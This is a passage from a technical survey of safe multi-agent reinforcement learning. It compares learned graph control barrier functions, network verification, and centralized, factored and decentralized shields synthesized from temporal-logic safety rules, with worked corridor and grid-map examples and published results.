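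Training used 8 agents and 8 obstacles and took about three hours on a desktop computer. The tests covered five kinds of simulated vehicle, from points, which set their own velocity, to a realistic model of the Crazyflie, a small drone. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run, a stricter measure than the one Qin and colleagues used. An agent counts as successful if it also reaches its goal.

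With 128 obstacles and either 256 or 1,024 agents, more than 98% succeeded, but these agents were vehicles with simple linear dynamics. For vehicles with nonlinear dynamics, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of over 55%, compared with less than 10% for the first version of the method, which Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) introduced in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*. Many agents still collided or failed to arrive.

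The hand-designed barriers in the comparison did not account for actuator limits. With a cautious setting, they were about as safe as GCBF+, but many agents never reached their goals. A more permissive setting required more force than the vehicles could produce. Nearly all agents reached their goals with InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes collisions, but its safety rate dropped significantly as the space became more crowded.

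### Deadlocks and a 2026 successor

Fewer GCBF+ agents reached their goals as crowding increased. Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlocks, in which agents block each other or stop in front of an obstacle. The goal-seeking controller does not plan a way around these blockages, and the barrier only prevents collisions. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ as its controller, leaves obstacles out of its scalability analysis for this reason.

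*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ready-made controller with a learned value function, which estimates the future penalty for an agent's distance from its goal and for its effort. The method, HJB-GNN, takes the action derived from this function and adds a push away from danger, whose strength is set by a multiplier λ. The Lagrangian methods described earlier use one λ for a whole policy, but here λ has a separate value for every state. It is zero when the original action already satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise just large enough for the corrected action to satisfy it. If every component of the action is penalized equally, this is exactly the correction that the quadratic program would make.

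HJB-GNN, also trained on 8 agents, had higher rates of safety and safe arrival than GCBF+ in tests with 256 and 1,024 agents, and its lead grew as the researchers added obstacles. It also guided up to eight real drones as they swapped places around obstacles without colliding. Wang, Shu and colleagues attribute the reduction in deadlocks to the value function, which accounts for long-term outcomes. That explanation seems incomplete, because the function's only input is the agent's position and motion relative to its goal, so it cannot represent a blocked route. GCBF+ also does far worse in these tests than in its own developers' tests, perhaps partly because the scenes are more crowded.

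### Learning without the equations of motion

The methods so far all need equations of motion. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, which needs only a simulator in which the agents can try actions and see what happens. It does not need a ready-made controller either.

DGPPO obtains a barrier from the agents' current policy. Let the safety margin be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the safe distance, and let h be the smallest margin an agent will have from now on if all agents follow that policy. Suppose the safe distance is 0.5 and an agent's distance from an obstacle is 1.0 now and will be 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.7. The margins are 0.5, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, so h is −0.1, and the agent is outside the safe set even though it is now twice the safe distance from the obstacle.

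This choice of h always leaves the agents a permitted action. Each step they take under the policy leaves one fewer state ahead of them, so the smallest margin over the remaining states cannot fall. The policy's own action therefore always satisfies the barrier condition inside the safe set. Estimating future outcomes under a policy is also a routine task in reinforcement learning, and DGPPO does it with a graph neural network similar to that of GCBF+.

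For a simulator that moves in steps, the barrier condition becomes

h(next) ≥ (1 − a)·h(now),

with a = 0.3. An agent must keep at least 70% of its margin from one step to the next. When an action satisfies this condition, training improves the policy's performance on the task as usual. When it does not, training ignores the task and reduces the violation. Only violations count, so a wide margin in one state cannot pay for a violation in another, as it could under a limit on average cost.

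The tests covered seven tasks in three simulators, including moving to targets, spreading out and jointly transporting an object. The baselines were InforMARL with several penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian with several settings for its multiplier. With 3 agents, DGPPO had the best task performance among the methods that stayed close to 100% safe, and it used the same settings throughout. The baselines tended to be either safe or effective, depending on the settings and the task. On one task, Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned barrier with the current safety margin, a common hand-designed choice, and the safety rate fell by about 15%.

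DGPPO makes weaker assumptions but needs more simulation. It runs the policy once with random exploration, to improve the policy, and once without, to learn the barrier. It was also tested with 5 and 7 agents on one task, far fewer than the 1,024 agents in tests of methods that know the equations of motion.

### What the designer still supplies

Learning removes the need for a formula, but much of the other prior knowledge remains.

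| Method | Model of motion | Guide to the goal | Agents in training | Most agents in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | equations | ready-made controller | 8 | 1,024 |
| GCBF+ | equations, linear in the action | ready-made controller | 8 | 1,024 |
| HJB-GNN | equations, linear in the action | cost for distance and effort | 8 | 1,024 |
| DGPPO | simulator | cost for the task | 3 to 7 | 7 |

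In every case, the designer also decides what counts as unsafe. For collisions, this takes one line of code that compares each distance with the safe distance. GCBF+ can therefore get its labels from simulation, without hand labeling. But the rule becomes part of the trained network, so changing it requires new labels and more training.

The designer also chooses the training scenes, and how well the barrier works depends on how closely they match the place where the agents will work. The researchers have tested some conditions that differ from training, such as more agents, more obstacles and, in one HJB-GNN experiment, a large moving obstacle. But Ballotta and Talak (2025) found in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Communication Delays* that safety can get much worse if training ignores message delays between robots. GCBF+ in its main form also assumes that all agents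 move in the same way, and *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) adapts graph barriers to mixed teams.

Unlike the filter of Cai and colleagues, none of the four methods protects agents during training. Their networks learn what is unsafe from states in which agents have collided or come too close. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it rules out learning from scratch on real vehicles.

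### Samples and proofs

The safety theorems require the barrier condition to hold in every state of the safe set, but training checks it only in the states that the agents visit. Qin and colleagues attribute the failures in their tests to this gap. They also derive a statistical bound on the probability that an agent breaks its conditions in a new run, if new runs resemble the training runs. Even if each agent has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking its conditions, about one agent in a group of 1,024 will do so per run.

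Building a condition into the network can narrow the gap. *VertexCBF* (2026) does this for dangerous states. Its learned barrier can never exceed the function that defines the safety constraint, so it cannot rate a state as safe when that function is negative. Meeting the limit on how fast h may fall still depends on training. The evaluation covered 15 systems and a real robot that avoided pedestrians.

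Another way is to verify the network after training, as in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). Bound propagation calculates limits on the network's output over a whole box of states. If the worst case within those limits satisfies the condition, so does every state in the box. If not, the verifier can split the box and check each part. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) cites a method that runs such a verifier during training.

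Verification becomes much harder with several agents. One of Qin's drones has eight state variables, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 10⁸ boxes to check. If only relative positions matter, two drones have 13 variables between them, and a drone and its four neighbours have 37, which would mean 10³⁷ boxes. A good verifier splits only the boxes that need it and so needs far fewer, but the number still tends to rise steeply with each added variable. In a graph barrier, one agent's condition also depends on its neighbours' actions, which depend in turn on their own neighbours. The evidence that the four multi-agent methods' trained networks are safe comes from simulations and, in some cases, flights with a few drones.

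## How is a shield computed from a written safety rule?

An engineer supplies a finite model and a written safety rule, and a program works out which actions the shield should block. The program can check every state because the model is finite, whereas a trained barrier network is hard to verify because it covers infinitely many states.

The technique comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching small correcting circuits to designs too complex to verify. In one example, a shield for a traffic light controller ensures that a highway and the farm road crossing it never have a green light at the same time, however complicated the controller is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the technique to a single learning agent, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended it to several.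 This section again uses their six-cell corridor, with the blue robot in cell 3 and the orange one in cell 4.

### Writing the rule

The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The operator □ means "always", and ○ means "at the next step". *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the simplest collision rule as its example, □¬collide, which means that there is no collision at any step.

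For the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues define d as the blue robot's cell number minus the orange robot's, so d is −1 at the start. With the blue robot's action written first, their rule is

□¬( d = 0
∨ (d = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay)))
∨ (d = 1 ∧ ((stay, right) ∨ (left, right) ∨ (left, stay))) ),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The first line forbids the robots to be in the same cell. The other two forbid the joint actions that make neighbouring robots collide. A rule about distance alone would miss one of these collisions. If neighbouring robots move towards each other, they swap places, and d jumps from −1 to 1 without ever being 0.

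Some rules also need the "next" operator. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank whose inflow valve wears out if it switches too often, so each setting has to last at least three seconds. One half of that rule is

□((open ∧ ○close) → (○○close ∧ ○○○close)).

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that.

Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The robot eventually reaches the end of the corridor" is not a safety property, because a robot that has not arrived yet might still do so. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

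### Turning the rule and the environment into automata

A program first translates the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one observation and one joint action per step and changes state accordingly. The corridor rule needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "error". Once the automaton enters the error state, it stays there.

Rules that refer to the past need more states. In the traffic light example, both lights must be red before the green light can pass from one road to the other. The automaton therefore has to track which road, if either, just had a green light. It has three states besides the error state: highway green, farm road green, and both red.

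The second automaton is the abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what is needed to check the rule. For the corridor, it describes how each joint action changes the distance. From d = −1, for example, (left, right) leads to −3 and (left, left) leaves the distance unchanged. The designer has to supply this model and decide which features of the real environment to include.

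The abstraction may be imprecise, but it must cover every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states this requirement for all methods with hard guarantees.

An abstraction that records only the distance between the robots does not hold enough information at the ends of the corridor. Suppose the orange robot is in cell 6, the blue one is in cell 5, and a command to move right leaves the orange robot where it is. The joint action (right, right) then causes a collision, although the rule above does not list it. The abstraction cannot distinguish this situation from two neighbours in the middle of the corridor, so to be correct it would have to treat (right, right) as dangerous for neighbours everywhere, and (left, left) too, because of the other end. One robot could then never follow directly behind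 the other. The designer can avoid this by recording whether a robot is at an end, or by removing moves into the wall from the available actions. The calculations below assume that these moves have been removed.

### Solving the safety game

The program now combines the two automata into a safety game. Each game state pairs one state from each automaton. In every round, one player, the environment, chooses the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the other player, the system, responds with a joint action. The system wins if the rule's automaton never enters its error state.

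Both robots belong to the system, so the game treats them as a single player with nine possible actions. A centralized shield, which checks the joint action of all agents, can therefore let the orange robot move left whenever the blue one does. The environment is the opponent, even when it consists only of a floor and walls, because the rule has to hold whatever the environment does.

The winning region is the set of states from which the system can keep the rule satisfied forever. The program finds it by working backwards from the violations. Let D₀ be the set of error states. Each pass adds the states from which the environment can force the game into the current set:

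Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {g : for some observation, every joint action leads from g into Dₖ}.

The program stops when a pass adds nothing new, which must happen because the number of states is finite. The remaining states are the winning region.

In the corridor, the first pass adds the states in which both robots are in the same cell, since the rule's automaton will move to "error" whatever they do next. The second pass adds nothing, because (stay, stay) keeps the robots apart in every state where they are in different cells. All those states therefore belong to the winning region.

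The computation ends so quickly because the robots can stop at once. The water tank cannot react as fast. It must stay below 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and in the worst case nothing flows out. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 litres or more is already unsafe, because the tank may reach 100. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, the next pass adds every level from 96 litres up. Opening a closed valve lets in up to 2 litres, and the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, so opening it is unsafe from 94 litres up. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Their complete game for the tank has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

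The winning region corresponds to the safe set of a barrier function. For a vehicle, the designer had to derive the last safe moment to brake from a formula. The backward search finds the last safe moment to act without a formula, but it only works when the number of states is finite.

### Reading off the shield

The shield permits an action if it leads to a state in the winning region, whatever the environment does. The table shows the result for the corridor while the blue robot is on the left. Under the shield, the robots can never change sides, so these are the only cases that occur.

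| d | Blocked joint actions (blue, orange) | Permitted joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (stay, left), (right, left), (right, stay) | 6 of 9 |
| −2 | (right, left) | 8 of 9 |
| −3 or less | none | 9 of 9 |

The entry for d = −2 follows from the game, because both robots would move into the single empty cell between them and d would become 0. The written rule does not list this as a forbidden action.

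If the robots propose (stay, left), ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield replaces it with (stay, stay) and gives the orange robot a penalty of −1. Two other safe joint actions, (stay, right) and (left, left), also change only one robot's action, so the requirement to change as few actions as possible does not determine which correction the shield picks. With (left, left), the orange robot would move left as it proposed, and the blue robot would receive the penalty even though it had proposed to stay. The choice between equally small corrections therefore affects what each robot learns.

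Minimising the number of agents whose actions change can also lead to odd corrections. Suppose two robots in neighbouring cells move towards each other. Stopping both would change two actions, and stopping only one would not prevent the collision. The only safe corrections that change a single action turn one robot around and let the other follow it.

### Masking and replacing

A shield can use either masking or replacement, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive and post-posed shielding. Both use the same winning region.

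Masking leaves the final choice of action to the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but masking can be difficult to add to algorithms that lack such a version. Replacement works with almost any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on two single-agent control tasks, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

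Masking is harder with several agents because the safe list for the starting position contains six joint actions, but each robot chooses only its own part. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agents choose first and then correcting the joint action. Giving each agent its own mask requires extra restrictions.

If the orange robot proposes "left" and the shield makes it stay, Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the environment's reward to "stay", since the agent may otherwise learn a false connection between action and reward. For the rejected proposal, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a penalty or the same reward that the replacement earned. With the same reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. A penalty discourages these proposals but doesn't guarantee that they will end, so the shield has to remain active after training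 in both cases.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks another only if they are all unsafe. This gives the agent more influence over which action is taken and lets it learn about several actions in a single step.

### What the shield guarantees

The system starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one permitted action and every permitted action leads to a state in the region. By induction, the system never leaves the region, and since no state in the region violates the safety rule, the system never violates it. This holds from the first training step and for any learning algorithm, because the proof does not depend on how the agents choose among permitted actions.

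Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks no more than it must, because every blocked action would, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, create a real chance of breaking the rule whatever the agent did afterwards. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) makes the same point by defining the most permissive shield, which is unique for a given model and rule. Unnecessary caution in a shield comes from the abstraction, whereas in a barrier function it can come from the designer's choice of the setting κ.

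The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as that abstraction allows. If the floor is wet and a robot told to stay slides into its neighbour, the distance changes from −1 to 0 under (stay, stay), which the corridor model rules out. The shield cannot prevent this collision. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the system automatically wins the game once the environment does something the abstraction excludes, so the shield permits every action from then on.

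The designer could add sliding to the model, but the shield would then have to block (stay, stay) for neighbouring robots and generally keep them further apart. This would be true even if robots slid only once in a million steps, because the game includes every possible outcome, however unlikely. If the model contains enough rare mishaps, the starting position may fall outside the winning region, in which case no shield exists for it. The designer then has to relax the rule or justify excluding some of the mishaps. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count as violations.

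Another option is a probabilistic shield, which blocks an action if the risk of a violation exceeds a chosen threshold. This limits the risk but no longer provides a hard constraint. Könighofer and colleagues explain that such shields usually look only a limited number of steps ahead, because even a very unlikely event will almost certainly happen if the system runs long enough. For example, a risk of 0.1% per step becomes about 63% over a thousand steps.

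### What is left to learn

The shield for the corridor contains no information about rewards, so it would permit the robots to stand still forever. The best behaviour from the starting position is for the blue robot to move left twice and the orange one to move right twice, so that each collects its reward of 10 at an end. The agents have to discover this by trial and error, while the shield prevents collisions.

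Leaving out information that does not affect safety keeps the model small. Könighofer and colleagues suggest omitting the temperature and even the destination from a delivery drone's safety model, since neither affects whether it hits a building. In the tank example, the heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know, but the shield needs only the limits on inflow and outflow. The agent learns how to save energy within those limits.

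If the rule refers to the past, the agent also needs to observe the shield's state. An agent controlling the valve cannot predict which actions are available unless it knows how long ago the valve last switched. With this information, the environment and a fixed shield together form an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so algorithms proven to find an optimal policy without a shield will find the best policy the shield permits. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues cannot claim the same for several agents, because most multi-agent algorithms have no such proof even without a shield. They rely on experiments to show that learning still converges.

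### Why the centralized shield does not scale

The game for a centralized shield includes every combination of the agents' actions and every combination of their states. On ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' grid maps, each agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. The table shows how the number of these combinations grows if the grid has 100 cells and the abstraction records every agent's position.

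| Agents | Joint actions | Joint positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 100 million |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10²⁰ |

The running time of the backward search grows only in proportion to the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has 500 combinations of position and action, two agents have 250,000 joint combinations and four have 62.5 billion. A rule that depends on past events multiplies the number of states further.

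Programs can save work by handling states in large sets instead of one at a time. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) does this with binary decision diagrams, which store sets in compressed form. It solved games described by circuits with several tens of one-bit memory cells, and thirty such cells have about a billion possible states. Könighofer and colleagues likewise report that current methods can handle models with billions of states. But such methods depend on regularities in the game. For games described by variables instead of an explicit list of states, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

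The other remedy is a coarser abstraction. Brenguier and colleagues merge states into groups and assume the game is in whichever state in the group most favors the environment. If the system wins this simplified game, it also wins the original one. The reverse does not hold, so merging states too coarsely can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. The search without abstraction was faster on most of their benchmarks, but a few could be solved only with abstraction.

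ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed each of their shields in less than two minutes on an ordinary computer, but failed to compute a centralized shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Much of the computation in such a game involves agents that cannot affect each other's safety. On an open grid of ten by ten cells, two agents are more than two moves apart in about 89% of their joint positions, so no joint action can make them collide in the next step.

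## What changes when the shield is split by region?

Factored shielding, the other method in ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' 2021 paper, avoids most of the computation that a centralized shield uses on agents too far apart to collide. The designer divides the map into regions, and a program computes a separate, much smaller shield for each one. Each shield checks whichever agents are in its region, so an agent changes shields when it moves to another region.

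Adalat and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with the first treatment of shields for several learning agents. They use "factorised" and "decentralised" as synonyms. This can mislead here because no agent runs a region's shield by itself, and neighbouring shields have to compare outputs at every time step.

### Assign, check, reconcile

At each time step, the agents propose a joint action, and the algorithm processes it in three phases.

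1. **Factorization.** The algorithm looks up which shield covers each agent's position. If an agent's move could take it across a border, the algorithm assigns the agent to the shields on both sides and translates the move. For the region the agent is in, the move becomes a request to leave. For the region next door, it becomes a request to join.
2. **Shielding.** Each shield checks the actions and requests of its own agents together. It replaces any that would break the rule with a default safe action, such as "stay".
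3. **Coordination.** An agent may cross a border only if one shield approves its departure and the other approves its arrival. If either refuses, the agent takes the default action.

Any agent whose final action differs from its proposal receives a fixed penalty, as under the centralized shield.

The coordination phase comes after the agents choose their actions and before they move, so every shield's output must arrive in that interval. For this reason, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis still class this kind of shielding as centralized in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They object that it assumes instantaneous communication with a central coordination algorithm, which they consider unrealistic in many environments.

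### A refused crossing in the corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues split their corridor in the middle, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6, so the blue robot in cell 3 and the orange one in cell 4 start on opposite sides of the border. The distance between the robots is no longer enough, so each shield records which of its cells a robot occupies, with one extra value for "outside".

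Suppose blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left. Orange's move becomes a request to leave the right region and join the left one. No other robot is in the right region, so the right shield approves the departure. Blue would still be in cell 3 when orange arrived there, so the left shield replaces "join" with "stay". Because the two answers conflict, the coordination phase makes orange stay in cell 4 and penalizes orange.

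The table follows this proposal and two others through the same steps.

| Proposal (blue, orange) | Left shield | Right shield | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, left) | refuses orange's arrival | approves orange's departure | (stay, stay) |
| (right, left) | refuses orange's arrival | refuses blue's arrival | (stay, stay) |
| (left, left) | approves orange's arrival | approves orange's departure | (left, left) |

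When the robots move towards each other, a centralized shield that changes as few actions as possible has to turn one of them around. The factored shields stop and penalize both, which seems the more natural correction. Of the nine joint actions, the two factored shields block the same three as the centralized shield, so the split removes no safe options when only two robots are in this position.

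### Why each shield must allow for a refused departure

Each shield comes from its own safety game, so it keeps its region safe for the same reason a centralized shield keeps the whole map safe. The proof has to show that the regions stay safe when agents cross borders.

If no agent requests to cross between regions, each shield outputs a safe joint action for its region, and these actions together are safe for the team. If an agent requests to cross and both shields approve, the move breaks no rule in either region.

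A refused arrival is harder to handle. It changes nothing in the region the agent tried to enter, but the agent stays in the region it tried to leave, where another agent may run into it. Suppose a green robot is in cell 5, behind orange, and blue stays while orange and green both propose to move left. The left shield refuses orange's move, so orange remains in cell 4. If the right shield had approved green's move on the assumption that orange would leave, green would also end up in cell 4.

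All shields check their agents at the same time, so the right shield cannot wait for the left shield's result. It has to permit only actions that are safe whether or not a departing robot manages to leave. In the safety game, the environment controls whether the departure succeeds. Green therefore has to stay in cell 5 until orange has left.

This precaution completes the proof but makes the shields more restrictive. If blue also moved left, all three robots could safely move together, and a centralized shield would let them. The factored shields let blue and orange move but make green wait, and green receives a penalty for proposing a safe move. When green reaches cell 4, the robot behind it has to wait too, so a line of robots crosses the border at a rate of one every two steps instead of one every step. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*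 (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes the same problem, with an example in which a shield rejects a valid move because it cannot tell whether the agent ahead will get into the next region.

The proof also assumes that the safety rule can be split by region. Collision rules can be, because two robots in different regions are never in the same cell, and each shield monitors any robot that is about to enter its region. But a rule that robots must never occupy neighbouring cells can be broken across a border between regions. If blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4, they break the rule, but neither shield has both robots in its region. A site-wide limit on how many robots may use their motors at once has the same problem. For such rules, the designer would need overlapping regions or stricter regional limits that add up to the global one.

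The cases do not include the one in which the new region's shield allows a robot to arrive but the old region's shield blocks it from leaving. This cannot cause a collision in the new region, because the robot does not enter it. It could matter for a rule that some region must never be empty, and a shield for that rule would have to treat arrivals as uncertain too.

### Two agents on four maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested factored shields on the four grid maps from their penalty experiments, with one shield for each 3-by-3 block of cells. Two agents learned with CQ-learning, and the rewards, number of runs and evaluation were the same as before. The agents did not collide on any map with either centralized or factored shields.

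| Map | No shield: steps | No shield: reward | No shield: collisions | Centralized: steps | Centralized: reward | Factored: steps | Factored: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.66 | 89.53 | 0.40 | 7.03 | 93.85 | 7.31 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 10.96 | 88.96 | 0.20 | 12.08 | 88.44 | 13.20 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 42.93 | 30.38 | 0.90 | 28.38 | 73.94 | 29.96 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 13.97 | 84.78 | 0.30 | 11.97 | 88.44 | 14.02 | 83.77 |

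No collisions occurred, even in the 5% of evaluation steps in which agents acted at random, because the shields filter random actions too. This confirms that the implementation behaves as proved. It is weaker evidence about real robots, because moves on these maps always have the outcomes assumed in the shields' model.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues state in their abstract and summary that neither kind of shield compromises the quality of the learned policies. The figures mostly support this for the centralized shield. It led to fewer steps and higher rewards than no shield on three maps, but reduced reward by about half a point on Pentagon. The researchers suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable.

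The claim is too strong for factored shields. Compared with unshielded learning, they did better on ISR and MIT, but their rewards were about 4 points lower on Pentagon and 1 point lower on SUNY. Compared with the centralized shield, they needed 0.3 to 2 more steps on every map. These differences are small, and the averages come without a measure of spread, but the increase on every map is consistent with the waiting at borders. In their discussion of learning performance, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues say that switching shields can cause delays and lead to less optimal policies.

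The MIT map is the clearest exception to the paper's summary. Reward fell by almost half, from 73.94 with the centralized shield to 37.96 with factored shields, yet the agents took only 1.58 more steps. At a penalty of 1 per step, the extra steps explain less than 2 of the 36 points lost. In the other seven shielded results, steps and reward add up to roughly 100, as expected if agents earn 100 for arriving and lose 1 per step. With factored shields on the MIT map, they add up to 68.

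The missing points may come from hitting walls, which carries a penalty of 10 each time. Unshielded agents on the MIT map also earned far less than their step count would suggest, so agents may just hit many walls there. The figure may also be a misprint, because 73.96 would fit the pattern of the other results. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues offer no explanation and describe the policies learned under the two kinds of shield as similar in quality.

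### Four agents

The grid maps show little about scaling, because the researchers could run CQ-learning with only two agents, and their centralized shield couldn't handle more than two either. To test a larger team, they used MADDPG, the algorithm that Cai and colleagues combined with barrier functions, on two navigation tasks called "cross" and "antipodal". In both, four particles have to reach their targets quickly without colliding. The original environment is continuous, so the researchers restricted positions to multiples of 0.1 and assigned each shield a block of 5 by 5 positions.

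In 20,000 training episodes, agents without a shield averaged about 207 collisions in the cross task and 14,419 in the antipodal task across ten runs. Agents with factored shields had no collisions in either task.

Rewards in the cross task were comparable with and without shields. In the antipodal task, the unshielded agents earned more, but they also collided about 0.7 times per episode. Each collision reduced their reward by only 1, and the rest of the reward depended on how close they were to their targets. Agents that accept collisions can take more direct routes, so any method that prevents collisions probably loses some reward. Delays at the borders between regions may add to the loss. The experiment can't separate these two effects because it had no centralized shield for four agents to compare with. A safe comparison policy, perhaps one written by hand by an expert, would have shown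 how much reward the agents lose because the shield is split.

Xiao and colleagues independently compared factored shields with their own dynamic shields, which merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. They ran CQ-learning with four agents on grid maps and averaged the results over five runs. Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions during learning, but agents with factored shields took more steps and earned less reward, which the researchers attribute to waiting at region borders. In a short version of the work, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan's *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)*, the dynamic shields came close to the benchmark, the step count of unshielded CQ-learning.

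That benchmark is not always demanding, because unshielded agents needed 42.93 steps on the two-agent MIT map, which can be completed in 18. Xiao and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they designed the rival method. Still, their result on grid maps with twice as many agents supports the safety claim of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, and it points to the same weakness as the step counts in the original experiments.

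### What the designer has to know in advance

Factored shields need an abstraction and a safety rule, as a centralized one does, and splitting the shield requires further decisions from the designer.

The designer of a factored shield must decide where to draw the borders between regions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew theirs by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automatic methods to future work. Smaller regions keep the games small but create more borders. An agent that travels in a straight line crosses a border every third step with blocks of 3 by 3 cells and every fifth step with blocks of 5 by 5. The location of a border also matters, because a border in a quiet aisle barely affects the flow of robots, whereas one in a busy doorway could halve it.

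The map must also be finite and known beforehand, because every region needs its shield before learning starts. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues could not use factored shields in an unbounded particle environment.

The designer also has to set the largest number of agents that a shield can monitor at once. Any agent may ask to join at any time, so the shield must cover every possible combination of agents up to that limit. The program can then compute the shield once and reuse it when different agents arrive. The published algorithm has no step for a request that would exceed the limit. Refusing the request automatically would be a natural addition, and it would be safe because the old region's shield has already allowed for a refusal.

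Finally, there must be a default safe action. A robot that moves from cell to cell can always stay put. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis note in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that environments without momentum generally have no states in which every action is unsafe. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues use a particle environment where an agent has momentum and keeps moving at its current velocity if it chooses "stay". They added a braking action, which needs more distance at higher speeds. A car refused entry just before the border may be unable to stop in time, so it would have to send its request at least one braking distance before reaching it. The published algorithm handles only the step in which an agent crosses.

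### When many agents meet

Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shielding relies on very few agents ever interacting, and that otherwise it doesn't scale significantly better. The size of the safety game illustrates this. On the 100-cell grid, each agent had 500 combinations of position and action. In the game for one 3 by 3 block, an agent is in one of nine cells or outside the block, and it can make one of five moves or ask to join or leave, which gives 10 × 7 = 70 combinations.

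| Most agents per block | Combinations in the block's game |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 343,000 |
| 4 | 24 million |
| 9 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The number of combinations still grows exponentially, but with the number of agents per block instead of the number on the whole map. This greatly reduces the total if the team is spread out. For ten agents, a centralized shield would have to handle about 10²⁷ combinations. If the grid is split into sixteen blocks with at most three agents in each, the blocks' games have about 5.5 million combinations in total. Adding agents elsewhere on the map does not make any of these games larger. Blocks with the same layout can share one shield, so the program computes it only once.

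The gain disappears if all nine cells of a block may be occupied. A designer can prevent this by capping the block at fewer than nine agents and refusing further arrivals. This keeps the computation manageable but makes agents queue. It works for a team of warehouse robots that obey the cap. On a public road, where a shield cannot keep human drivers out, the cap would have to cover the heaviest traffic that could occur.

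Shields become too large to compute much sooner when agents have speed as well as position. Brorholt and colleagues study a line of cars that adjust their acceleration to keep a safe distance. They tried to compute a centralized shield for three cars, only two of them controlled by agents, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% complete. The computation finished, in 78 minutes, only after they reduced the largest permitted distance between cars from 200 to 50. Computing a regional shield that had to track the same speeds and distances for three cars would require solving a game of similar size, however short the rest of the road was.

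Merging shields does not remove this difficulty either. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their dynamic shields merge into a single centralized shield when all agents gather in one place.

The objection therefore holds for crowds and for fast vehicles that follow each other closely, but not for large teams whose members seldom meet. It is less certain how much interaction factored shields can handle in practice. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do not report the limit per region that they used in the four-agent tasks, and they tested no larger team, so the advantage for dozens or hundreds of agents is inferred from the algorithm's design, not shown by experiment.

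## Can each agent carry its own shield without communication?

Factored shields have to compare their outputs at every time step, so they depend on a fast and reliable connection. Decentralized shielding avoids this dependence by giving each agent its own shield, which turns the agent's observations into an action mask. All agents choose at the same time without knowing what the others will do, so every combination of actions that the masks allow must be safe.

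### What independent permissions lose

Adalat and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward. A centralized shield can permit all three safe joint actions because it checks both choices together.

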